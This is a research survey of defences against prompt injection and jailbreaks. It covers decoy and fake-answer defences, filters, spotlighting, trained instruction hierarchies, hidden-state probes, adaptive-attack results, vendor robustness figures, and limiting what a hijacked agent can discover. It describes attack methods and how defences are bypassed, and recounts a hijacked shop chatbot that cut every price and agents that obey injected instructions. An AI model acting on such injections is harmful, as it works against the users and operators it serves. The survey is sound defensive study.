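A defender could instead use prompt injection to tell the attacking agent to reveal its model. In a test with five models, the injection never produced the right name in 30 runs, while the Shibboleth decoy produced it in 14 of 15. Every agent that received the injection recognised it, and many concluded that they were in a trap. A request for the model's name attracted less suspicion when it looked like an ordinary part of connecting to a service.

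Knowing which model an attacker uses doesn't reveal who the attacker is, but it could help a defender connect separate incidents and test defences against the software attackers use. Honest customers should rarely meet these decoys, since they have no reason to ask an unknown server for a substation's credentials. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts, including one by an agent that Shibboleth identified as DeepSeek-V4.1, a model outside the original 15. The method has so far been used against agents that break into ordinary network services, and its effectiveness against agents that probe chatbots is still unknown.

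### Giving an attacker false answers

Many jailbreak attacks are automated. One model writes a request, a program sends it to the target, and a second model, the judge, rates the answer. The program uses the rating to improve the next request. A plain refusal is useful feedback because the judge can easily recognise it.

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, calculate how this favours a patient attacker. Let b be the share of harmful answers that the defence fails to block, and a the share of real successes that the attacker's judge overlooks. In the worst case for the defender, every request would work if the defence did not stop it. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds and the judge notices is then

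1 − (1 − b(1 − a))^N.

If the defence misses 1% of harmful answers and the judge overlooks 3% of successes, the attacker has a 62% chance of identifying at least one success within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500.

Soosahabi and Namsani propose replacing the refusal with an answer that looks like a success but contains nothing useful. If the judge accepts a share g of these fakes, they will make up most of its apparent successes. An attacker who has time to check only one apparent success by hand will find a real one with a probability of at most

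b(1 − a) / (b(1 − a) + g(1 − b)),

no matter how many attempts the program makes. The attacker can respond with stricter judges or by checking more answers. Soosahabi and Namsani measured the effect with a panel of six judges, which was either lenient (at least three had to accept an answer) or strict (at least four had to accept it, with higher scores):

| Harmful answers the defence misses | Attacker's judges | Fakes accepted | Real successes rejected | Highest success rate with one check | With five checks |
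|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lenient | 71% | 3% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 1% | Strict | 8% | 18% | 9.4% | 38.9% |
| 5% | Lenient | 71% | 3% | 6.7% | 29.3% |
| 5% | Strict | 8% | 18% | 35.0% | 88.4% |

False answers therefore give strong protection only if the defence already catches nearly everything and checking takes the attacker a lot of effort. They add little to a defence that misses 5% when the attacker uses a strict panel and five checks.

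The researchers also ran three attack programs against two small models, with 50 harmful goals for each combination of program and model. Real successes fell from 41 of 300 runs with ordinary blocking to one of 300 with false answers. The programs reported success in 217 of the runs with false answers, but in 207 of those the apparent success was a fake produced by the defence. Part of the benefit came from programs stopping at the first apparent success.

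In a further test, the researchers told one program's judge to expect answers that looked cooperative but were useless, and had it confirm each success by repeating the request. Even so, 35 of the program's 37 reported successes were fakes. It really succeeded in two of 50 runs, compared with five under ordinary blocking, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Two other systems use the same idea. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents ProAct, which acts only when the target model refuses a request. A second model then writes a fake response based on a short summary of the request, and a third checks whether the response looks harmful enough to convince an attacker. Some fake responses are harmless text in a code such as Morse, which looks like an attempt to hide something.

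ProAct reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in half of its 96 test settings, but it was much less effective in some others. Against X-Teaming, an attack that develops over a whole conversation, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 100% to 9% for one model and from 86% to 33% for another. On a different benchmark, the second model's rate fell only from 79% to 69%. ProAct acts only after the model refuses a request, so it can't help when the model fails to recognise that a request is harmful.

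*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that becomes more deceptive as a conversation looks more hostile. One agent delays the attacker with vague replies, another gives misleading answers, a third records the attacker's methods, and a fourth coordinates the other three. In tests with 100 hostile conversations of three to ten turns, attacks succeeded 6–14% of the time against HoneyTrap, depending on the model, compared with 11–26% against the best of four other defences. The newest models in the test date from 2024. Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap also held up against adaptive attackers.

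The greatest danger for honest users is a false answer to a reasonable question. After a refusal they know to look elsewhere, but they may act on a convincing fake, which could be serious if they asked about a medicine or a chemical spill. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct had no effect on a benchmark of harmless instructions, but a model has little reason to refuse such instructions. Li and colleagues used 100 harmless conversations, mostly standard tasks in areas such as writing, maths and programming. Neither set provides much evidence about people whose legitimate questions resemble an attack.

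HoneyTrap's examples show how similar harmless requests and attacks can be. A request for an article about a politician's substance abuse counts as harmless, while one of the attacks leads up to a defamatory article about a president's addiction. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study how false answers affect honest users, and they accept that people may sometimes need a clear refusal. They think false answers may suit systems where agents deal only with other agents.

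When Soosahabi and Namsani directly asked a model without the usual safety-trained refusals to write misleading answers, some of the answers were harmful. Their final method avoids this by shuffling the words of the request before a model expands them into text.

False answers are less promising against prompt injection, because the attacker can often see whether the attack worked. An attacker who wants an agent to send them private files, for example, only has to check whether the files arrive. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their calculation. Someone trying to extract a system prompt is easier to mislead, since they usually have no real copy to compare with the result. PromptKeeper's dummy prompt already takes advantage of this, and the resulting answers could still help an honest user.

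## Can malicious instructions be kept out of a model, or ignored by it?

An injection succeeds only if the attacker's text reaches the model and the model acts on it. Filters try to keep such text out. Other defences let it in but mark it, train the model to ignore it, or monitor the model's internal activity for signs of it. Some of the newest models resist nearly every attempt in certain tests, but attackers who can adapt to a defence and keep trying still often succeed. Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement among specialists that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve it, according to The Decoder.

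### Filtering text on its way in

A filter is usually a much smaller model than the one it protects. Its developers train it to tell known injections from harmless text. The application passes each incoming web page, email or tool result to the filter first, and the filter returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, the application can delete the text, attach a warning or stop the task.

Filters are easy to install, but they classify a passage without information about its purpose. The sentence "The accounts department must receive a copy of every invoice" could be a real office rule or an attempt to steal invoices. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many successful injections looked harmless in this way. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

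Even when a filter is right to discard an email, the agent can't summarise it, so an attacker who fails to hijack the agent may still stop it from doing its job.

### Marking the text a model should not obey

Spotlighting, a technique Microsoft researchers published in 2024, leaves untrusted text in the context but makes it look different from everything else. In the simplest version, the application puts special markers around the text, and the system prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can insert it early to make the untrusted passage seem to have ended, so two other versions change the passage itself. One puts an unusual character between all the words, and the other encodes the whole passage, which suits only models that can decode it reliably.

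A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

Both methods are cheap and work with a rented model, but the model can still give the attacker's words more weight, as Ye and colleagues' results with tags suggest. Designs such as CaMeL avoid this problem by restricting what untrusted text can influence, whether or not the model would obey it.

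### Training a model to rank instructions

Model makers can also train a model to follow their published ranking of instruction sources. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described one way to do this, called the "instruction hierarchy". They created examples in which instructions from different sources either agreed or conflicted. They then trained the model to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fitted the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise to answer as though it were not there.

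Malicious instructions are harder to ignore when the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. Someone who asks an agent to set up a program according to its manual expects the agent to follow the manual, within limits. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be safer but much less useful. The model therefore has to judge whether each step serves the user's request, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

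StruQ and Meta SecAlign are more specialised forms of training that put injections into the data part of many training examples and train the model to carry out the user's request anyway. This is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks. How well it works depends on whether the model learns to resist injections in general or only the kinds it has seen.

### A larger collection of attacks, a weaker defence

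*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how this can go wrong. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm, the University of Waterloo in Canada and Zhejiang University in China ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

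| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which the tool hijacked the model | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

In three of the four setups the researchers tried, the tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. They think this is because each tool, once it found a trick that worked, reused it on task after task in slightly different words. Both tools include checks to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

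Damianakis and Psounis offer a reason to expect this. They think attacks built on the same strategy lie close together, while different strategies are separated by gaps that a search making small changes rarely crosses.

Both retrained copies were probably harder to hijack than the unprotected model, because the researchers chose 40 test tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against that model. The two collections also came from different tools and differed in more than size. A gap of eight tasks out of 40 is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

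The researchers then built their own system, PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for a technique it has not used before. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against the two small models trained this way in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original, so it had not become resistant simply by abandoning tasks whenever something looked suspicious.

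### Looking for an injection inside the model

A detector can also examine the model's internal activity instead of the text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, did this with eight open models of between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. When a model has processed its context but not yet written the first token of its reply, its internal state at each layer is a list of numbers, h. For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier that calculates

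z = w · h + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from examples. The probe converts z into a probability that the latest tool result contains an injection. It learned to detect the presence of an injection, regardless of whether the agent went on to obey it.

Dong and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks such as handling bank payments and travel bookings. They tested the probes on examples whose task type, system prompt and attack were all absent from the training data. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen step with an injection higher than a randomly chosen step without one, so guessing would give 0.5. The figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best layer of each model using the same test data.

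A probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.909 after training on only 256 examples. The fully trained probe also worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did. A company that rents a closed model and can't see its internal state might therefore run a small open model alongside it as a detector.

Many of the agents followed the injection even when the probe had detected it. In some cases the agent never mentioned the risk in its written reasoning, and in others it did but acted on the injection anyway. Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe to trigger a response. When its score exceeds 0.5, the application inserts a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning and keeps doing so for the next three steps. The following table compares this with a simpler defence that attaches a reminder to every tool result. The attack figures are shares of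 3,408 trials for each model and defence, all in difficult settings.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Reminder on every tool result | Warning triggered by probe | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
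| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

The probe helped most with the smaller models. For the two largest in the table, the reminder alone worked about as well, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal state. Inserting the warning at every step gave similar protection without a probe, but most of the models then completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks.

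Dong and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on two of the models. In one, a program kept rewriting injections until they hijacked the agent. In the other, the injection included a request not to represent the attack internally. The probes still scored at least 0.956. However, the first attack selected injections for their effect on the agent, not for their ability to fool the probe. An attacker with copies of the agent and the probe could try to hijack one and fool the other at the same time, as researchers have already done with image classifiers and the detectors meant to protect them.

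### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that such tests are weak evidence of how the defence would cope with someone trying to beat it. They tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, choosing for each defence the automated method they thought most likely to work. Each method proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

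Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks did much better:

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised wording against jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
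| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether untrusted text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

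These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Automated adaptive attacks raised all three rates to 95% or more.

Most of the successful attacks on the three specially trained models imitated a higher-ranking source, even though two of the models had been trained specifically to resist injections. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. Training helped image classifiers only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training, and then only against the types of attack they had used.

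MELON and Data Sentinel both rely on keeping something secret from the attacker, so they are a useful test of how much secrecy helps. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Reconnaissance therefore helped, but most attacks would have succeeded without it.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios and defences, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Having many participants raised their score, because one success by anyone was enough.

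*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), by a different group, also found that existing defences were less successful than their developers had reported. Like Nasr and colleagues, it recommends testing with varied tasks and adaptive attacks, but it puts more emphasis on whether the protected model remains as useful for general work. A defence that blocks most attacks has little value if it makes the model much worse at its intended tasks.

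Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and let those facing filters see the filter's confidence score, which a real product would usually hide. The researchers say they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was. Their results are strong evidence against relying on any of the 12 defences, but they don't show what a typical criminal could achieve.

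### One attempt or two hundred

As with repeated jailbreak attempts, a small chance of success adds up. With an independent probability p per attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. A model that resists 99% of attacks can therefore still be unsafe against someone who tries repeatedly.

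In practice, attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards. The first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, more than 99% would have succeeded by the 24th. The rate was probably lower because some scenarios were easy to attack, while others resisted everything the attacker tried. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded after 200 attempts.

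The attack success rate per attempt matters most for mass attacks, which get roughly one attempt at each target, while the rate after many attempts matters more when an attacker can keep trying the same target.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards.

### How robust are current models?

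Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the most detailed recent figures. That model already has a successor, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in several settings, with and without extra safeguards. The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

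| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attack program | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attack program | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
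| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The attacks in the first three rows came from versions of Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic considers these tests deliberately favourable to the attacker, because Gray Swan trained the tool on the same scenarios used in the tests.

In the coding tests, another safeguard, meant to stop people misusing the model for hacking, had the side effect of exposing other users to a model that was easier to hijack. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5.1. Injections in coding tasks often set off this classifier. With the stronger attack program, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from one of its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful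 attack.

That zero is encouraging, but the two models' results are not directly comparable. Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and these may have contained different attacks from the ones it diverted. Gray Swan had also trained the earlier version of Shade against older Claude models, so its attacks may have been better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Fable 5.1.

Anthropic notes elsewhere that browser agents are particularly exposed, since any page, advertisement or script they load could contain an injection. But the browser test was less demanding in one respect, because the attackers had developed their injections against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer ones. The injections still worked on some newer models without safeguards, but nobody had adjusted them to get past the safeguards. The result of zero in 1,100 attempts therefore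 doesn't show how well the product would resist an attacker who could practise on it.

### Comparing companies

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of several companies' models, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks come from public competitions and were chosen because they worked on many models. Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company. Its rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

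Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because many of the attacks were designed for those models and they usually do worse as a result. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had some.

Scores on the benchmark also change when its contents change. The Decoder reported attack success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's September figures, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the benchmark, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. The September tests also included the handover to older models, but Anthropic found that this did not make the models less robust on this benchmark, so most of the increase probably came from the new attacks.

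In October, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Sol had scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the second score counts single attempts, about 29 of every 1,000 indirect injections succeeded. These scores can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5.1, because the two models' scores come from different tests. The gap between OpenAI's two scores is more informative, since indirect injections are the main danger for agents that read web pages and email.

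The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of in which any attacks succeed against Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an obvious interest in saying so. If it is right, though, Gemini 4 Carbon resists every attack in the other benchmarks PromptArmor knows of but is still open to attack.

### Do these defences at least make attacks harder?

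The usual reply to studies like Nasr and colleagues' is that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Most attackers have limited time and skill, and every failed attempt uses up some of their resources. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They think filters are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks, as long as nobody treats them as a complete solution.

Anthropic's figures support this reply more in some settings than in others. In the harder coding test, the safeguards raised the average number of attempts per success from about two to about eight. That would greatly reduce the damage from a mass email, but it would barely slow down someone who could automate the attempts. Even with the safeguards, repeated attempts succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, however, only about one in 1,400 attempts succeeded.

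Ordinary attackers may also be much less effective than the best automated tools. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct entries in two public injection competitions succeeded. Many of those entries were presumably experiments, so the figure is better evidence of how much trial and error an attack takes than of how safe the systems were.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Both are good reasons to expect lower success rates outside the laboratory, but they apply less to widely sold products, because attackers can practise on their own accounts or on imitations of the product.

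## What can an injected instruction learn from inside the system, and can that be limited?

An attacker whose injection gets past the filters and the model's training can use the model to find out what else is within reach. This stage is called discovery, and Brodt and colleagues found no mitigation for it. Developers can still reduce what an attacker learns by limiting what the model can access. That works well when the task is narrow, but poorly for an agent whose job is to search everything its user owns.

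### What a hijacked model can look through

A hijacked model can read everything already in its context and use its tools to fetch more, for example from a mailbox or a shared drive. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance what is there, because they can inject general instructions for the model to find out what the application is for, what data it holds and what actions it can take, then choose an action and carry it out.

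The findings can guide the model's next step, or they can go back to the attacker, who then prepares a better injection. Sending them back requires a way to get data out of the system.

| What the model can find | Could an outsider learn it beforehand? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The application's purpose and rules | Often, from a leaked or extracted prompt | Little, since the model needs them |
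| Its tools | Usually, if the product is public | Showing only the tools the current step needs |
| The user's messages, files and memories | Rarely | Loading only the data the task needs |
| Passwords and access keys | Rarely | Keeping them in separate software |

### The 2024 demonstration

Only one of the 36 cases in Brodt and colleagues' survey shows discovery. In *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a chatbot for an imaginary online shop. The chatbot used a language model to turn customers' requests into database queries, which the application then ran. To answer the objection that an application is safe as long as attackers don't know its logic, they attacked the chatbot as a customer who knew nothing about how it worked.

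The attack message contained a jailbreak followed by a fixed list of general questions, none of which mentioned shopping. The model correctly answered that it had been helping customers of an online shop. It listed the private data it could supposedly access, suggested several ways to benefit the customer at the shop's expense, and chose to lower the prices. It then wrote a query that took 10% off every product. The query used the right table and column names. The attacker had never seen these names, but the application had put them in the model's context.

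The model's inventory wrongly included credit card numbers and medical records, although neither of the two database tables described to it contained any. The error didn't matter here because the model chose an action that used real information, but an attacker who wanted the card numbers would not have obtained any.

Cohen and colleagues show the model's output but give no success rate, and they treat whether a real database would accept the query as a separate question. Their countermeasures are limits on message length and on the number of calls to the model, plus detectors for jailbreaks and self-copying prompts. None of these targets discovery, though a length limit would make it harder to fit in a long list of questions.

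The survey, which runs to January 2026, contains no later example. In its July 2026 release, MITRE still rated the discovery of an agent's configuration as demonstrated but not seen in a real attack. A current model would probably produce a more accurate inventory, but the most robust current models are also much harder to hijack.

### Why attackers rarely need discovery

An attacker can learn much of what an injected prompt could discover before injecting anything, and more reliably. Two programs that test agents for weaknesses gather this kind of information to identify targets before they attack. *ASPIRE* (2026) starts from an agent's specification and links each place where outside text can arrive, such as a mailbox or calendar, to the tools that read it, and then to the tools that could do harm. *MUZZLE* (2026) monitors a web agent during a harmless task and ranks the places where an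 attacker could plant text, using factors such as how visible each place is to the agent and whether an ordinary user could write there.

A stranger may not have that much access to the target, but can often practise on an imitation of it. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a study of personal agents, the attacker relies on this practice, gets only one attempt at the real agent and cannot see how it reacts.

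Attackers may be able to learn an agent's settings without communicating with it. *PolicySniff* (2026) infers which actions need the user's approval by observing how the agent runs on a shared graphics processor. It measures how accurately this method recovers the approval rule, but not how much knowing the rule would help an injection.

A scripted attack also has fewer ways to go wrong, because each question to the model is another chance for the model to refuse, misunderstand or make something up.

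Preparation is less useful for learning about a particular victim. The attacker in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* doesn't know which model the agent uses, what is in its memory or what rules its user has added. Discovery could provide this information, so it is probably most useful against personal agents, which differ between users.

The low count also depends on what counts as discovery. AgentFlayer, another case in the survey, stole credentials from a coding tool, but Brodt and colleagues record no discovery in it. An injection that tells an agent to search for passwords has a fixed goal, yet the agent still has to look around to find them. MITRE classes such searches as Credential Access, so they wouldn't count as discovery under its scheme either.

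### Loading less data

D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, adds nothing to the survey. Its entry for MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* technique has no defences linked to it yet. But several defences built for other purposes leave less for an injected instruction to discover.

One way to limit what an injected instruction can learn is task-conditioned data minimisation, in which a trusted second model sits between the user's data and the agent and passes on only what the task requires. Brodt and colleagues cite the AirGapAgent system as an example and rate the method as hard to deploy. Developers have to run two models, write rules for what each task needs, and update those rules when the application starts to handle new kinds of data. If the second model filters too strictly, it can also withhold something the agent needs.

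Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier, and the message contains a hidden injection. One version of the assistant loads everything it might need during the day. In the other version, ordinary software fetches the message and passes it to a model with no tools.

| | Full context | Minimal context |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The company's whole system prompt | A request to summarise the text |
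| Data | The message, recent emails, contacts, memories of past conversations | The message |
| Tools | Search mail, open files, send email, edit the calendar | None |
| What the injection can reveal to the model's new master | Company rules, colleagues' names, current business, which files exist, how to send data out | Almost nothing the attacker didn't write |
| Possible next step | Find unpaid invoices and email them to the attacker | Distort the summary |

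The minimal version would expose more if a colleague had forwarded the message with their own comments. It also doesn't stop an attack that puts the wrong bank account number in the summary, which could cost the company a lot of money. Data minimisation can't prevent this because the attack needs no data beyond the message itself.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply and attach the latest contract. The assistant needs to find a file and send an email, so the minimal context has to grow. If the model decides what to load after reading the supplier's message, the injected instruction can make it load more. The application should therefore decide what to load from the user's request, before the model reads the message. This is impossible for some requests, such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", because the assistant can't know what it needs until it has read the email.

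### Can a model hold private data and keep quiet about it?

The alternative is to give the model all the data and tell it what not to share. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. Each test gives a model a task, a privacy policy and a document about a user. In one kind of task, the model books a medical appointment. The clinic needs to know when the user is free, but not their insurance number. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the outside party and tries to get both the information it needs and the information it shouldn't have.

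There are 7,852 tests in ten areas of life, with five kinds of policy and five kinds of attack. Each conversation gets two scores:

privacy = 1 − (protected details revealed / all protected details)

utility = details shared for the task / all details the task needs

The leading models withheld over 99% of protected details. GLM-5.1 had the best average of the two scores, at 94.6 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 at 92.6. Some other models protected privacy by sharing too little. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, withheld 98.3% of protected details but shared only 74.7% of those the task needed.

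Several small models did much worse, which matters because people often run small models on their own devices to keep their data private. Zheng and colleagues tried to help three weak models with PrivacyChecker, which analyses whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate in its context:

| Model | Privacy alone | Privacy with PrivacyChecker | Utility alone | Utility with PrivacyChecker |
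|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-3B | 48.3% | 75.8% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 57.8% | 63.7% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.3% | 56.5% | 78.1% | 78.5% |

PrivacyChecker only slightly reduced the useful work the models did, but all three still leaked a lot. The gain for Ministral may be smaller than it looks, because elsewhere the paper reports a privacy score of 62.0% for that model without the defence.

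The most damaging attack was a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which narrow down a protected fact without asking for it outright. Gradual questioning over several turns also worked well. Neither needs the commanding language that injection filters look for.

The models faced an easier situation in these tests than a hijacked agent would, so the best ones may be less trustworthy with private data than the results suggest. The outside party could talk to the model but couldn't make it open more files, and only one of the five attacks used prompt injection. The scoring also missed details that a model revealed in different words, so the real leakage was probably somewhat higher.

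Minimisation doesn't depend on how well the model resists an attack. If the assistant never loads the user's medical history, and has no tool that can fetch it, no question can extract it. POLAR-Bench doesn't measure how much minimisation helps, but its results suggest it would help least in domains like recruitment, where average privacy was lowest, at 73.3%, compared with 88.5% in housing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the risk is higher where sensitive details are closely tied to the task, and a minimiser would have to let those details through.

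### Showing only the tools a step needs

Developers can apply the same idea to tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool the agent can see as a power it holds permanently. It proposes revealing a high-risk tool only when the next step requires it and the agent is authorised to use it. An email assistant would not see its sending tool while reading a message, so an injected instruction to report what the assistant can do would produce a short and fairly harmless list.

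A less restrictive approach leaves all the tools visible but discourages the model from using the more powerful ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes telling the model in its system prompt to prefer tools with fewer permissions, and training it to treat more powerful tools as a last resort. Either method could reduce careless use of powerful tools, but an attacker can still use an injection to find out that they exist.

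Restraint is also unreliable under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attack cases each in two setups. When the agents chose each action after seeing the result of the last, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Making the agents plan first reduced the rate for Gemini 3 Flash by 20.0% and helped every other model except DeepSeek-V3. However, a fixed plan makes it harder for an agent to deal with surprises. These figures measure successful attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of what hiding the tools would achieve.

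Hiding tools may achieve little for a well-known product. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the AI agent's security documentation, lists no specific defence against someone who asks the agent what tools it has. It rates the remaining risk as low because the tools are "generally documented", though it suggests considering controls on which tools are visible. An attacker who has read the manual can name a hidden tool in an injected instruction, so hiding it won't help unless the software also refuses the call.

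OpenClaw rates the risk to data within a session as medium because the agent can read that data by design. It keeps different senders' sessions apart and recommends removing sensitive data from the context.

### Keeping passwords out of sight

Passwords and access keys are easier to protect than other data because a model rarely needs to read them. An email assistant has to be able to send messages, but separate software can add the password after the model generates the send request. This is one of the few defences against discovery that have almost no effect on useful work.

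According to MITRE, developers often put keys in an agent's configuration files for convenience, even though dedicated software for storing secrets exists. A hijacked agent may also find passwords that employees have left in notes, shared documents or code. A company has to find and remove these passwords before the agent can retrieve them.

Keeping a password secret from an agent stops an attacker who hijacks the agent from taking the password and using it later without the agent, but the hijacked agent can still use the tool that the password unlocks.

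### Noticing an agent that looks around

An agent that explores with its tools leaves a record of its tool calls. If a user asks for a summary of one email and the agent lists every folder on the company's shared drive, something has probably gone wrong. But a model that only reads its own context makes no tool calls, so it leaves nothing unusual in the log until it answers or acts on what it found.

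*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's record before the agent makes a high-risk tool call. A second model receives the user's request, the proposed action and the source of each value in it, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It also receives text that the agent retrieved but did not cite, because a hijacked agent may attribute an injected value to the user.

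A monitor that runs only before dangerous actions may stop a theft, but by then the injected instruction has already led the agent to explore the system. To catch the exploration, a developer would have to treat listing files and folders as high-risk too. That would cause many false alarms, since an agent looking for a lost contract also opens a lot of folders. The alarm would be most reliable for narrow tasks such as summarising one email, but for those the developer could leave out the tool that lists folders.

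## How can a hijacked agent be kept from doing harm?

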